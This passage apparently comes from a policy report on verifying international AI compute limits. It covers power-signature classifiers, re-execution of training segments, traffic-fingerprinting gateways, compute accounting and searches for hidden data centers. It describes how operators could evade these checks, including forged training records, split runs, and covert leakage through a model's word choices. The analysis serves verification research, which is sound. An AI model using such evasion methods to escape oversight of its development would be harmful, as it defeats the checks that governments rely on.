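| Inference requests that arrive in regular waves | No | 100% |
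| Asynchronous training, whose steps do not keep a regular rhythm | Yes | 47–100% |

The five loads that were not training scored as training in at least 97% of traces. Some of these results follow from the set-up. The simulation gives discarded training exactly the same power pattern as real training, so no classifier could separate them. A faster meter would not help either, because the chips do the same work and the software only throws away the result.

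The last three kinds of non-training work matter more in practice because an honest operator might run them. On a single Nvidia A100 chip, Kimpson and colleagues measured a cycle between 0.31 and 0.45 hertz that came from the chip's own power management. Dominion's real training site cycled at 0.4 hertz, within that range, so an inspector could not tell the two apart by frequency alone. The size of the swings might help, because cycles from separate controllers partly cancel out in a large cluster, while the swings of synchronized training add up.

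Two of the three classifiers also missed some training, failing to recognize 41% and 53% of the asynchronous traces. The third recognized all of them. These figures come from one simulated form of asynchronous training, and real systems may behave differently. Of the four properties that make uranium particles good evidence, the power rhythm is therefore weakest on being specific to the activity. Inspectors could use it to decide which site to visit or what to ask, but they would need other evidence to show a breach.

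### Measurements on real chips

Researchers can learn more by measuring each chip directly. Side channels are physical by-products of computing, such as power draw and heat, that reveal something about the workload. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200, a data center chip. They made 930 five-second recordings at about 10 million readings per second. The chip ran 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion weights, and 25 kinds of non-AI work.

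A training step has three phases: a forward pass through the model, a backward pass that traces the error to each weight, and an optimizer update that changes the weights. Inference needs only the forward pass. The update stands out because the chip's power use dips during it, as memory speed limits how much the chip can compute.

Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen before. Always guessing "training" would have been right 55% of the time. With far fewer readings, about 38,000 per second, the classifier was still 95% accurate.

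However, the test covered only one part of inference, processing prompts. It left out generating replies, which is a large part of what a chatbot does. Processing a prompt is the same computation as the forward pass in training, so distinguishing it from training is a demanding test. But the results cannot show how the classifier would classify a normal inference service.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used the sensors that Nvidia builds into its chips. They read power, temperature, memory use and six other values once per second. They made 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, from a laptop chip to data center chips in eight-chip servers. Their classifier told training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. It recognized 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. When they left one chip type out of the classifier's training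 data and tested the classifier on that type, accuracy was above 99% for ordinary workloads.

At a site with 10,000 chips running only inference, a 3% false-alarm rate would produce about 300 false flags in every round of 30-second readings, so inspectors would have to look for large groups of chips flagged together. The method also relies on sensors that the operator's own software reads, so the results apply to inspections only if special hardware guarantees that the readings are genuine.

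### Comparing a chip with its declared work

Both classifiers learned from examples of training. In November, Kimpson (2026) tried a different approach in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. The operator declares what a chip will run, inspectors record that work, and a monitor later raises an alarm if the chip does anything else. This method needs no examples of training and, like nuclear safeguards, starts from a declaration.

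Kimpson recorded 62 runs on one H200 chip, 23.4 hours in total, measuring its electrical current about 200,000 times per second. The declared work was reading prompts, generating replies and standing idle, all with one small model of 168 million weights. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. It wrongly flagged 0.6% of windows when the chip was generating replies and 0.1% when it was idle. Most of the detection figures come from recordings Kimpson had already used to develop the method, but the false-alarm rates come from recordings made on a separate day.

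On that day, the monitor raised an alarm when three of five consecutive windows looked wrong. It caught all 188 episodes of undeclared training, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. However, the chip was busy for only 29 minutes of that time. The monitor raised no alarm in those 29 minutes, but a test that short cannot rule out a true rate of up to about six false alarms an hour.

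An alarm from this monitor indicates undeclared work, which may or may not be training. The monitor was also in alarm 99.8% of the time when the chip ran undeclared non-AI work. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an inquiry and may have an innocent explanation.

The approach depends on good recordings of the declared work. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of the recordings, the monitor flagged all prompt reading. With recordings from only one day, it also wrongly flagged 29% of reply generation on other days. A more dangerous mistake was to leave idle time out of the recordings used to teach the monitor what was normal, but include it in those used to set the alarm threshold. The monitor then missed all 188 training episodes and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors could catch this mistake by running known training on the chip and checking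 that the alarm sounds.

Classifiers also have trouble with unfamiliar work. Kimpson tested two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifier, trained on different sets of recordings. One labeled 2.4% of the prompt reading as training, and the other labeled all of it as training.

The table lists the four experiments. Their rates are not directly comparable because the tests used different workloads and recording lengths.

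| Study | Data | Measured at | Training detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari, June | Real, 1,404 runs, up to eight chips | Chip's own sensors | 98.9% | 3.06% |
| Gargiulo and Kulp, September | Real, 930 recordings, one chip | Power cable | 97% accuracy over three categories | Included in the 3% of errors |
| Kimpson and colleagues, October | Simulated, 200 traces of each kind | Whole building | 96–100% | 1%, set in advance |
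| Kimpson, November | Real, 62 runs, one chip | Power cable | At least 99.9% | 0.6% generating replies, 0.1% idle |

In these studies, most attempts to disguise training failed. A few succeeded at least part of the time, though these usually made the training less efficient.

### From eight chips to a whole site

These results don't simply scale up to a cluster. A single chip never pauses to exchange data with other chips, and that pause produces the strongest rhythm in a building's power draw. On the A100, the training rhythm changed the power draw by only about 0.4%. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) recorded the power draw of real H100 chips ten times a second during training and inference, but it too relied on a model to estimate the load of a whole site.

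A building may also run many jobs at once. *Do Co-Located AI Training Jobs Synchronize?* (2026) describes the usual assumption that separate jobs keep independent rhythms, so their power swings partly cancel out. For *N* equal jobs, the combined swing would then grow with the square root of *N*, while average power grows with *N*. Relative to average power, a hundred such jobs would swing a tenth as much as one job. This could help inspectors ignore small permitted runs, but it could also make training harder to detect in a building with many customers.

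Engineers are also trying to remove the swings, because they can damage equipment and disturb other electricity users. Cheerla and Yogarathnam report that Southern Company, an American utility, limits the variation in a site's power to 10 megawatts at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 hertz. A synchronized cluster of 100,000 chips could vary by several times that amount. NVIDIA has built power smoothing into its GB200 chips that limits how fast demand can change and keeps it from falling below a minimum level.

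An honest operator could therefore weaken the signal by following its utility's rules. If a battery smooths the power draw, inspectors can put a second meter between the battery and the chips. They can't do that when the chips smooth it themselves, so an agreement would need tests on each new generation of hardware.

### Training that contains inference

These experiments treat training and inference as separate activities. This suits pre-training, in which a model learns from a fixed collection of text and the chips mostly run forward and backward passes. Developers now often add reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many attempts at a problem, software scores them, and the training software changes the weights to make successful answers more likely. The cycle then repeats with the new weights.

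Generating those attempts is inference, and it can take up most of the run. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a major computing burden that pre-training does not have. Its share of the run depends on the model, the task and the length of the answers. *SortedRL* (2026) puts it at up to 70% of computing resources for answers of up to 16,000 tokens. In one test in *TAILROLL* (2026), generation took 1,946 of the 3,135 seconds in each step, or 62%. A faster method reduced that share to 53%.

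*CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports a still higher share in training two models, with 8 and 30 billion weights. In the main stage of reinforcement learning, generation took 81% of the time for the smaller model and 87% for the larger one. In an earlier stage with shorter answers, it took only 37% and 23%.

The smaller model spent 373 of the 462 seconds in a typical step generating answers. A power meter would correctly show inference during this time, even though the chips were taking part in a training run. If the model generated its answers in one unbroken stretch, a five-minute recording started at random would have a 16% chance of capturing only inference. A full step also takes more than a hundred times as long as the slowest cycle in the October detector's range. Inspectors who watched continuously could still look for the shorter periods in which the chips update the weights.

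Newer systems make training harder to identify by its power use because they split the work between groups of chips. *ReFlow* (2026) describes systems that generate answers on one group while another updates the weights. If the groups were in different buildings, the building generating answers would look like an ordinary inference site for the entire run.

An agreement would therefore have to say whether the computation used to generate answers counts toward the size of a training run. Suppose the threshold is 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and a developer uses 2 × 10^25 to update the weights and another 2 × 10^25 to generate the answers. The run exceeds the threshold only if both count. The time shares above don't measure how much computation goes into generating answers. Memory speed limits token generation, so a chip usually performs fewer operations per second when it generates answers than when it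 updates weights.

Including the generated answers would better reflect the work that goes into the model. But inspectors would then have to separate answers generated for training from those generated for customers, and the chips may do exactly the same computation for both. A power meter cannot show whether the answers go back into training.

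## Checking that a declared training run is what the operator says

Under Daley's rule, an operator has to declare a large training run before starting it, which gives inspectors a description to test so they don't have to rely on power readings alone. They need to determine whether the run happened as described, with the declared data, code and amount of computation, and whether the site's declared workloads account for all the computing its chips did.

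An operator could declare that a training run used 2 × 10^25 FLOP when it used twice as much, or it could report a run accurately and carry out a second one in secret.

Baker and colleagues separate these two questions and add two more: whether the confirmed work complies with the rules, and whether the country has data centers it never declared. A violator has to get past only one of the four checks, so an inspection system is about as strong as its weakest check. Small violations can also add up, for example if an operator splits a run between a declared site and a secret one. To allow for this, Baker and colleagues suggest setting each check's threshold below the agreed limit, perhaps at half of it.

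### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues group the possible methods into six layers. Each layer is a set of similar methods that could in principle answer all four questions, so if one layer failed, inspectors could rely on the others.

| Layer | What inspectors would rely on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records that the chips make of their own work | Inspectors must trust whoever designed and made the chips |
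| Network taps | Data copied from the cables between chips or servers | Nobody has a complete method for interpreting the data |
| Analog sensors | Power and similar readings, combined with re-execution of declared work | The estimates are imprecise |
| Whistleblower programs | Employees who report violations | A small, loyal team may stay silent |
| Interviews | Employees who give something away | Some people lie well |
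| National intelligence | Spying by the other governments | Third parties cannot easily check the findings |

The last three layers are the closest to ready, because governments already use them to enforce other laws and agreements. The technical layers need more work. Ansari rated 20 hardware methods in April 2026 and found that cloud providers' billing records, which show how many chip-hours each customer used, can be used now. Counters built into chips and cryptographic proofs of training still require research. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies will need 18 months to four years to develop the built-in features, and that it will take another four years before enough chips have them.

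The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, but developers report the compute figures themselves. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all lacked an independent technical way to check them.

Chips with the right security features would give inspectors the clearest view. Secure boot lets a chip run only approved low-level software, which could sign a certificate for every job recording which code and data produced which weights. But these features have a poor security record. According to Baker and colleagues, Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of related technology. Some flaws are in the hardware, so no software update can fix them. Replacing 4 million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

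### How re-execution works

Inspectors can check a declared run without trusting the chips that carried it out by repeating parts of it on other chips. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed using this kind of re-execution to police large training runs. The idea adapts proof-of-learning, a method that Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021 so that developers could prove they had trained a model themselves. In outline, the procedure has five steps:

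1. Before training, the operator fixes the code, the settings, the random seed and the order of the training data, and sends the inspectorate a cryptographic fingerprint of them.
2. During the run, the operator saves a checkpoint at regular intervals and sends a fingerprint of each one. The work between two neighboring checkpoints is a segment.
3. After receiving the fingerprints, inspectors pick some segments at random.
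4. The operator loads the starting checkpoint and the data for those segments into a trusted cluster, a small set of chips that both sides have secured and cut off from outside networks. The cluster checks the files against the fingerprints.
5. The cluster repeats each segment and compares the weights it gets with the ones the operator recorded.

The recorded result passes if

‖W′ − W‖ ≤ ε

where W is the operator's weights at the end of the segment, W′ is the weights from the repeat, and ε is the tolerance. The double bars stand for the overall size of the difference. To find it, the software squares the difference in each weight, adds up the squares and takes the square root.

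The operator has to commit to its records before segments are chosen at random for checking, because otherwise it could run only those segments honestly. *SciCheck* (2026), a November proposal for checking scientific training runs, takes its random numbers from a source that does not exist until after the commitment, such as the next block of a blockchain. It also measures the difference relative to how far the weights moved during the segment, because a fixed tolerance would be easy to meet when the weights hardly changed.

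Suppose an operator divides a run into 1,000 segments and invents the results of 100 of them. Inspectors who repeat 29 random segments have a 95% chance of including at least one invented result. Repeating them takes 2.9% of the original run's computation. For the earlier example of 10,000 chips running for 100 days, that is 29,000 chip-days, or about a month on a trusted cluster of 1,000 similar chips.

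Storage is a smaller burden. If a full checkpoint of the example model takes 5 terabytes, 1,000 checkpoints fill about 180 large hard drives. After each pass through the training data, *SciCheck* lets the developer delete the checkpoints that inspectors did not choose, which reduces the storage needed. But developers of large language models often use most of their data only once, so inspectors would need to choose segments more than once per pass.

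The trusted cluster may be the hardest part to provide. It must run the operator's software on suitable chips, and both governments must believe that nobody has tampered with it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". Shavit expects the cost of checking to grow in proportion to the amount of computing under inspection, and thinks operators would accept a 1% overhead much more readily than a 20% one.

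### Connecting the records to the chips

Re-execution can confirm a declared run, but an operator would not offer the records of a secret one. To create evidence of secret runs, Shavit proposed software built into each chip that would briefly pause the chip at random moments and fingerprint the weights in its memory. A large model does not fit on one chip, so each fingerprint would cover only a piece of it.

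Inspectors would later pick some chips at random, read the stored fingerprints of model weights, and ask the operator for records of the training runs that produced those weights. A secret run would leave fingerprints that the operator could not explain. If the operator faked an explanation, rerunning the claimed training might expose it.

Shavit calculated how many chips inspectors would have to examine for a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run within 30 days of its end, assuming that each chip records a fingerprint every ten days on average. If the owner has 100,000 H100 chips, inspectors would need to examine about 770 chips a year for a run of about 10^25 FLOP, but only 60 for a run of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, because the larger run involves far more of the chips.

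Shavit also estimated the staff needed to monitor 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching a 10^25 FLOP run anywhere would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If one inspector can examine 1,000 chips a year, the work would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

This part of the proposal depends on chip security features that are not yet ready, and many chips already sold do not have them. Shavit also had no reliable way for the software to tell training from other work, such as a climate simulation, so some chips would have to be exempt. The inspectorate could then vouch only for the chips that the operator let it monitor.

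### What researchers have built since 2023

Most later work has improved methods for checking declared runs. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) combines re-execution of a few segments with less compute-intensive tests that inspectors can run on all of them. These tests include checking for odd jumps in the model's performance on data held back from training and for unusually large changes in the weights between checkpoints.

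*OVIG* (2026) applies re-execution to a commercial contract. A customer publishes the task and the tolerance, and a provider trains the model and commits to its records. A committee then repeats a random selection of the work, and the provider is paid only if every selected part passes. A treaty would need a different penalty, but the sequence of commitment, random selection and repetition would be the same.

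Other projects protect the records without repeating the computation. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a platform that takes in a training job, records fingerprints of the data, the model and the outputs, and signs them. Anyone can later detect a changed file, but they have to trust the platform that signed the fingerprints. In *Training Witnesses* (2026), each signed record contains fingerprints of the weights before and after a step. The records form a chain from the starting weights to the finished model, and a missing or replaced step would break it.

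The most complete demonstration so far is a language model called Open-1B. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes how its developers released the training data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 training steps. Anyone can repeat any step on an ordinary processor, an Apple chip or a consumer Nvidia chip and get exactly the same numbers, so this check needs no tolerance for numerical differences. However, the main calculations ran several times slower than with standard software. The model is also small, with about 1 billion weights judging by its name, compared with 400 billion in the earlier example.

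### Small numerical differences

Most training runs are not exactly repeatable, even when the operator is honest. Chips round each result to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers affects the total. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding a second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then adds that to 1,000 and rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

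The order of arithmetic operations can change with the type of chip, the number of chips sharing the job and the batch size (the number of inputs they process together). *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) lists these causes for inference. In training, small differences build up because each step starts from the weights that the last one produced.

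Engineers have made quick progress on this problem, mainly for inference. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that common software on Nvidia chips already gives identical results when run again under the same conditions. The exceptions involve "atomic" operations, in which parallel parts of a program update the same number in whatever order they finish. If inspectors know the batch size, chip type and software version, they can often reproduce the results of inference exactly.

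Identical results are harder to get when those conditions change. In September 2025, the company Thinking Machines Lab made a model with 8 billion weights give the same output 1,000 times, whatever the batch size. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that this reduced the chips' throughput by about 61.5%. Another team, SGLang, then cut the loss to about 34% and helped extend the method to reinforcement learning. If a training run lost 34% of its throughput, 100 days of work would take about 152 days, a delay that a developer in a close race would resist.

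Different chips can also give different results for the same calculation, which is a problem if the trusted cluster doesn't have the same chips as the operator. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* presents a method that gives identical results on three generations of Nvidia chips. The method covers one common type of calculation inside an AI model, and inspectors would need identical results for every type.

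Until exact repetition is practical, inspectors need a tolerance high enough for honest runs to pass but too low for a forger to exploit. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes how to replace training examples with different ones while keeping the change in the weights almost the same. An operator could use this to pass re-execution while lying about its data. For Daley's rule the risk is modest, because swapping examples does not make a run smaller. The risk would be more serious under a rule that banned certain data, such as genetic sequences of dangerous viruses.

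### Fabricated records

Some false records would pass even if inspectors repeated the training exactly. An operator could report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last one ended. This would be an obvious way around Daley's rule. Four declared runs of 10^25 FLOP might each fall below a threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, even though together they trained one model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

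Shavit's remedy is to require every run to start from random weights that a public formula generates from a short seed, so that inspectors can recompute them. But developers often have honest reasons to continue training an existing model. An agreement would have to permit this and add the earlier computation to the new run's total.

A forger could also join parts of different runs into one record. Every segment would then be genuine except the one at the join, and inspectors who repeat 29 of 1,000 segments have only a 2.9% chance of picking it. The low-compute tests that cover every segment are better suited to finding the join, since the weights would probably change abruptly there.

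The operator can also disguise what its code does. Baker and colleagues describe a program that looks like training software but copies in finished weights hidden in the "training data". Rerunning it would produce exactly the declared result. To guard against this, inspectors could require the operator to split its code into the standard parts of training and keep the part that updates the weights short and simple. They could then replace the part that calculates the changes to the weights with their own version and check whether the result stays the same.

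A random data order also makes forgery harder, because a forger cannot arrange the examples to steer the weights toward a chosen result. Reinforcement learning weakens this defense, because the operator cannot commit beforehand to answers the model has not yet generated. Inspectors would also have to regenerate some of those answers from the recorded weights and random seeds, and check that they match the operator's records.

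Nobody has proved that any set of tests will catch every forgery. Other researchers found ways to fool the original proof-of-learning method, and Shavit set a harder goal than the method's inventors did, because a government might use more computation to forge a record than to do the run. But inspectors can keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does with some of its methods, so the operator must commit to its records without knowing every test they will use.

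### Fingerprinting the traffic in and out of a cluster

Re-execution starts from files that the operator supplies, while network monitoring gives inspectors evidence from the cables. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., June 2026) proposes placing a gateway device on every link between a data center and the outside world.

The gateway first removes places where the operator could hide a message. Data travels in packets, and each packet has a header with some fields that the sender can set freely. The gateway replaces these with random values that both sides help generate. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule, because the operator could otherwise encode a message in the time between them.

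The device then calculates a fingerprint of each group of packets and sends only the fingerprints to the inspectorate. Both sides record when each fingerprint arrives. The operator receives a copy of the device's output through an optical splitter, a passive part that divides the light in a fiber, and can confirm that nothing else is leaking. Each side uses its own processors and watches the other's, so neither has to trust a chip it does not control.

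The operator keeps the full data. Inspectors later choose some of the traffic fingerprints and ask the operator which declared workload produced each one. A secure facility repeats the workload and checks whether its output gives the same fingerprint. If the operator has misreported one record in 1,000, checking 3,200 random fingerprints gives a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

Cankaya and colleagues estimated the storage needed for a site with 100,000 chips that sends out 200 million tokens a second. Even with very wasteful formatting, the operator would need about 1,260 petabytes to store a year of traffic. The hard drives would cost €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data center. The inspectorate would store up to 200 petabytes of fingerprints.

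These are calculations, and nobody has yet built and tested the complete device. A software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical data center link carries 100 gigabits per second, roughly 2,500 times as much. Similar equipment that cleans up packet headers already works at that speed, so Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team could build a demonstration in a few months.

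The design also assumes that data can leave only through the gateway. But data could leave on an employee's hard drive, through a hidden radio, or as a signal sent along the power lines. Someone would have to guard the building against all of these.

The largest remaining leak is through the model's own answers. An operator can pass information through small choices of words, and inspectors cannot detect this if they allow slight differences when they repeat the computation. Cankaya and colleagues estimate this leak at about 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, a site with 200,000 chips working at full capacity could send out 40 megabits per second, enough to export the 800-gigabyte example model in under two days. Requiring the repeat to match exactly would prevent most of this leakage. Cankaya and colleagues cite DeepSeek's V4 model, released in April 2026, as a sign that a leading model can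 run with repeatable results and little apparent drawback.

The proposal focuses on sites that answer customers' requests. A training site exchanges much less data with the outside world. At four bytes per token, the 14.5 trillion tokens in the earlier example take up 58 terabytes, which could enter over a single 100-gigabit link in about 77 minutes. Inspectors would therefore learn little from the total volume of traffic. The fingerprints would be more useful, because the operator would have to explain any large file that left the building.

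An operator could still train a secret model and keep it inside the data center. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that their gateway stops results from leaving but does not directly prevent hidden work. If the model found a flaw in an enemy's software, the operator might need to send out only a few thousand characters to describe it, far less data than the model's weights.

Taps on the cables inside the building would capture data more closely tied to the training itself. Baker and colleagues calculate that a single tap could fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less, so inspectors could store only samples. They say no one yet knows how to tell from this data whether a cluster ran only its declared code.

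### Balancing the computation

Even if every declared workload is genuine, the chips may also have run undeclared ones. Inspectors would use compute accounting to look for these, much as they use a nuclear material balance to look for missing uranium.

| | Nuclear material balance | Compute accounting |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total | Last physical count, plus receipts, minus shipments and waste | Number of chips × peak speed × utilization × time |
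| Compared with | A new physical count | Operations in the confirmed workloads |
| Difference | Material unaccounted for | Unexplained computation |
| If the difference is large | Inspectors can measure the material again | Inspectors can only study records from the time |

Utilization, the fraction of its peak speed that a chip achieves, is the main source of error in the balance. The other terms in the computing column are fairly easy to establish, but utilization can range from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the work and the software.

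A site with 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, could do 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days at full speed, or about 3.1 × 10^25 at 40% utilization. Suppose the operator declares a run of exactly that second size, but inspectors know the utilization only to within 5 percentage points. If it was 45%, the chips did another 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP that the declaration doesn't cover, which is one and a half times the computation Shavit lists for PaLM, a leading Google model from 2022.

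The same amount of work would occupy 1,250 chips for 90 days at 40% utilization. Inspectors counting chips would quickly notice if 1,250 of the 10,000 were missing, but they could not tell from a balance with this error whether 1,250 chips' worth of computation had gone to another project.

One such gap, 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP over 90 days, is too small to hide a training run above a threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP. But eight similar sites could together contribute 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP to a shared run in 90 days, and a single site could reach that total in about two years. At a site with 100,000 chips, the same 5-point error would leave 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP unexplained in 90 days, enough for an undeclared run above the threshold.

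Large nuclear plants have a similar problem, because a percentage error that is harmless at a small facility can hide a violation at a large one. If a plant processed 8 tons of plutonium a year and measured it to within 1%, the uncertainty would be 80 kilograms, ten times the significant quantity.

### Reducing the error in the balance

Baker and colleagues outline three ways to do the accounting. The simplest is to count how many hours the chips were active and assume that the operator did its declared work efficiently:

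chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × best achievable utilization)

This makes it hard to hide work behind a claim of inefficiency, but it also penalizes honest operators with slow software. Suppose inspectors assume 40% and an honest operator achieves only 35%. Its declared work then accounts for 787,500 of the site's 900,000 chip-days, and the other 112,500 look suspicious. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could help such operators improve their software, possibly for a fee, since the operator would save on electricity. But few governments would want to make a rival's training more efficient.

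The second way is to estimate the number of operations from the electricity the chips used. Power meters are accurate, but the number of operations per unit of energy varies with the type of arithmetic, how much data the chips move and how hot they are. When Meta trained Llama 3, its training speed varied by 1–2% with the time of day. Training software also often recalculates intermediate results to save memory, so the chips may do more operations than expected from the model's size.

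The third way is to compare each chip's detailed power readings with its declared work, hour by hour. Kimpson's single-chip monitor, described earlier, is an early version of this. Inspectors could count the hours that match and investigate the rest, without needing to know the exact number of operations.

Combining the methods would help, because the trusted cluster can also time a segment when it repeats it. If the operator says a segment took three hours and an equivalent set of chips needs only two, inspectors can ask what the operator's chips were doing for the third hour. If measurements like this reduced the error from 5 points to 1, the unexplained computation every 90 days would fall to 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP at the site with 10,000 chips, but would still be 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP at the site with 100,000.

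An operator with a secret run has a reason to exaggerate its declared work, because the excess can account for the computing power the secret run used. It could declare the same job twice, or submit code containing pointless calculations that it never ran. Inspectors can search for duplicates and useless code, though Baker and colleagues expect useless code to be harder to find. Work unrelated to AI, such as a physics simulation, needs separate checks, but inspectors can often repeat samples of it in the same way.

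Accounting also makes records harder to forge. Inventing a convincing training history may take a great deal of computation, and if the operator does it on declared chips, that computation has to appear in the balance.

### What a confirmed run says about the model

If these methods work as intended, inspectors can establish, with some chance of error, how many operations a declared run took, what data and code it used, and which weights it produced. The number of operations is enough to apply Daley's rule, which requires only that runs above the threshold be declared and monitored.

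Shavit noted in 2023 that developers could not reliably predict a model's abilities from the amount of computation used to train it. Inspectors therefore have to give the model tasks and examine the results to find out whether it can help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network.

Re-execution makes safety tests more meaningful by identifying the right weights to test. Without it, an operator could hand over a weaker model for testing and keep the stronger one. Inspectors could load the confirmed weights into the trusted cluster, run the tests there, and later compare fingerprints to check that the operator is using the same model. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. The pilot used security features built into chips.

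*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judged in 2024 that the science of evaluating models was still at an early stage, and that many important properties might remain impossible to verify even with secure access to the right model. A developer can also change what a model does through further training that uses far less computation than the original run. A test result therefore applies only to the exact weights tested, and inspectors would have to repeat the test after each change.

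## Finding data centers that were never declared

Re-execution, compute accounting and power meters work only at data centers that inspectors know about. An operator could avoid all of them by training its model in an undeclared building, much as Iraq hid its plant at Al Tarmiya. Inspectors need outside information to find such a building.

### How the IAEA compares its information

The IAEA assigns each state a state evaluation group, a team of agency specialists who compare the state's nuclear declarations with inspection results, satellite images, trade data and open sources such as scientific papers. A state might declare no enrichment research, for example, while its engineers publish papers on centrifuge rotors. The agency would ask the state to explain the inconsistency, and could request a visit if the answer did not resolve it.

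Satellite images are only one part of this work. Xinhua reports that the IAEA acquired more than 2,800 commercial images in 2025, or about 15 for each state under safeguards. That is enough to watch selected places but not to search whole countries.

Analysts also need to know what a secret plant would look like. The IAEA says specialists from 13 countries and the European Commission helped it define a model undeclared facility. The model gives standard times for processing enough material for one bomb and lists the equipment, industry and knowledge a state would need to build and run the plant. An AI inspectorate could define a model hidden data center in the same way.

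### The broader conclusion

If the IAEA finds no sign that a state has diverted declared material, and no sign of undeclared material or activities, it can conclude that all the state's nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. The IAEA calls this the broader conclusion, reviews it every year, and in practice draws it only for states with an Additional Protocol.

According to the IAEA, 137 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force in 2024, and 75 of them received the broader conclusion. For another 61, the agency concluded only that declared material remained in peaceful use, because it was still evaluating whether they had anything undeclared. In 2025, the number of states receiving the broader conclusion was again 75, with 63 under evaluation, according to an EU statement (2026).

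A state can also fail to receive the broader conclusion without doing anything wrong. The agency found nothing in Ukraine in 2025 that raised a proliferation concern, but it could not draw the conclusion because conditions outside Ukraine's control prevented it from verifying some declared material. The United Arab Emirates received the conclusion for the fourth year running (Rasheed, 2026, *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?*).

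The agency does not express the conclusion as a probability, but a simple formula shows why finding nothing can count as evidence. If *p* is the chance before a search that a hidden site exists, and *m* is the chance that the search would miss it, then the chance that a site exists after the search has found nothing is

p × m ÷ (p × m + 1 − p)

If *p*, the chance that a hidden site exists, is 20% before a search that would miss half of all hidden sites, finding nothing reduces it to 11%. Three independent searches of this quality that find nothing would reduce it to 3%. But if all three look for the same feature, such as rooftop cooling fans, they would all miss a site without visible fans, and the chance would stay near 11%.

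The IAEA has never drawn a broader conclusion about the United States or China. As nuclear-weapon states, they offer selected facilities for safeguards, and the agency's conclusions cover only the material in those facilities. Daley's rule would therefore require a kind of finding that nuclear inspectors have never had to make about either country.

### What a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would need

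Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI computing, publishes the formulas it uses to estimate a site's power in Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Combined, they give

site power = chips × server power per chip × 1.14 × peak PUE

The factor of 1.14 accounts for other computing equipment in the building. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of the whole site's power to that of its computing equipment, so it accounts for cooling and electrical losses. Epoch AI normally assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others.

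A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would need 17 to 20 megawatts in total, of which its roughly 313 server racks would draw 12.5.

Known AI sites are much larger. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) estimates that Google's data center in Nebraska has 237 megawatts of computing equipment, with the combined performance of 199,000 H100s. That is about 1.2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent (the amount of computing that one H100 provides). TechSpot reports that Epoch AI estimated Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio at about 691 megawatts.

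Power per unit of computing is falling. Epoch AI projects that the Omaha site will have 904,000 H100-equivalents using 395 megawatts in 2028, or 0.44 kilowatts each. At that rate, the hidden cluster's computing equipment would need only 4.4 megawatts. A detection method that works only above a fixed number of megawatts will therefore miss more computing every year.

Most of what a large AI site needs leaves some evidence outside the building, though an operator can hide or avoid much of it.

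| Feature | Possible evidence | How an operator could hide or avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | A substation in satellite images, utility records | Generate power on site or share a factory's connection |
| Backup generators | Rows of rectangular units, air quality permits | Do without them and restart from a checkpoint after a power cut |
| Cooling | Fans, chillers or cooling towers | Put the equipment indoors or release the heat into a river |
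| Construction | Repeated images of cleared land, foundations and roofs | Convert an existing building |
| Chip deliveries | Sales, shipping and customs records | Buy through intermediaries |
| Staff | Job records, witnesses | Use a small, carefully chosen team |

Inspectors have the most time to find an undeclared data center while it is being built. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that Epoch AI found the time from construction to operation ranged from just over a year to about 3.6 years. Satellites that photographed a new site every three months would take at least four images before it opened. A converted warehouse would give less warning, because most of the work would take place under an existing roof.

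### What satellite surveys find

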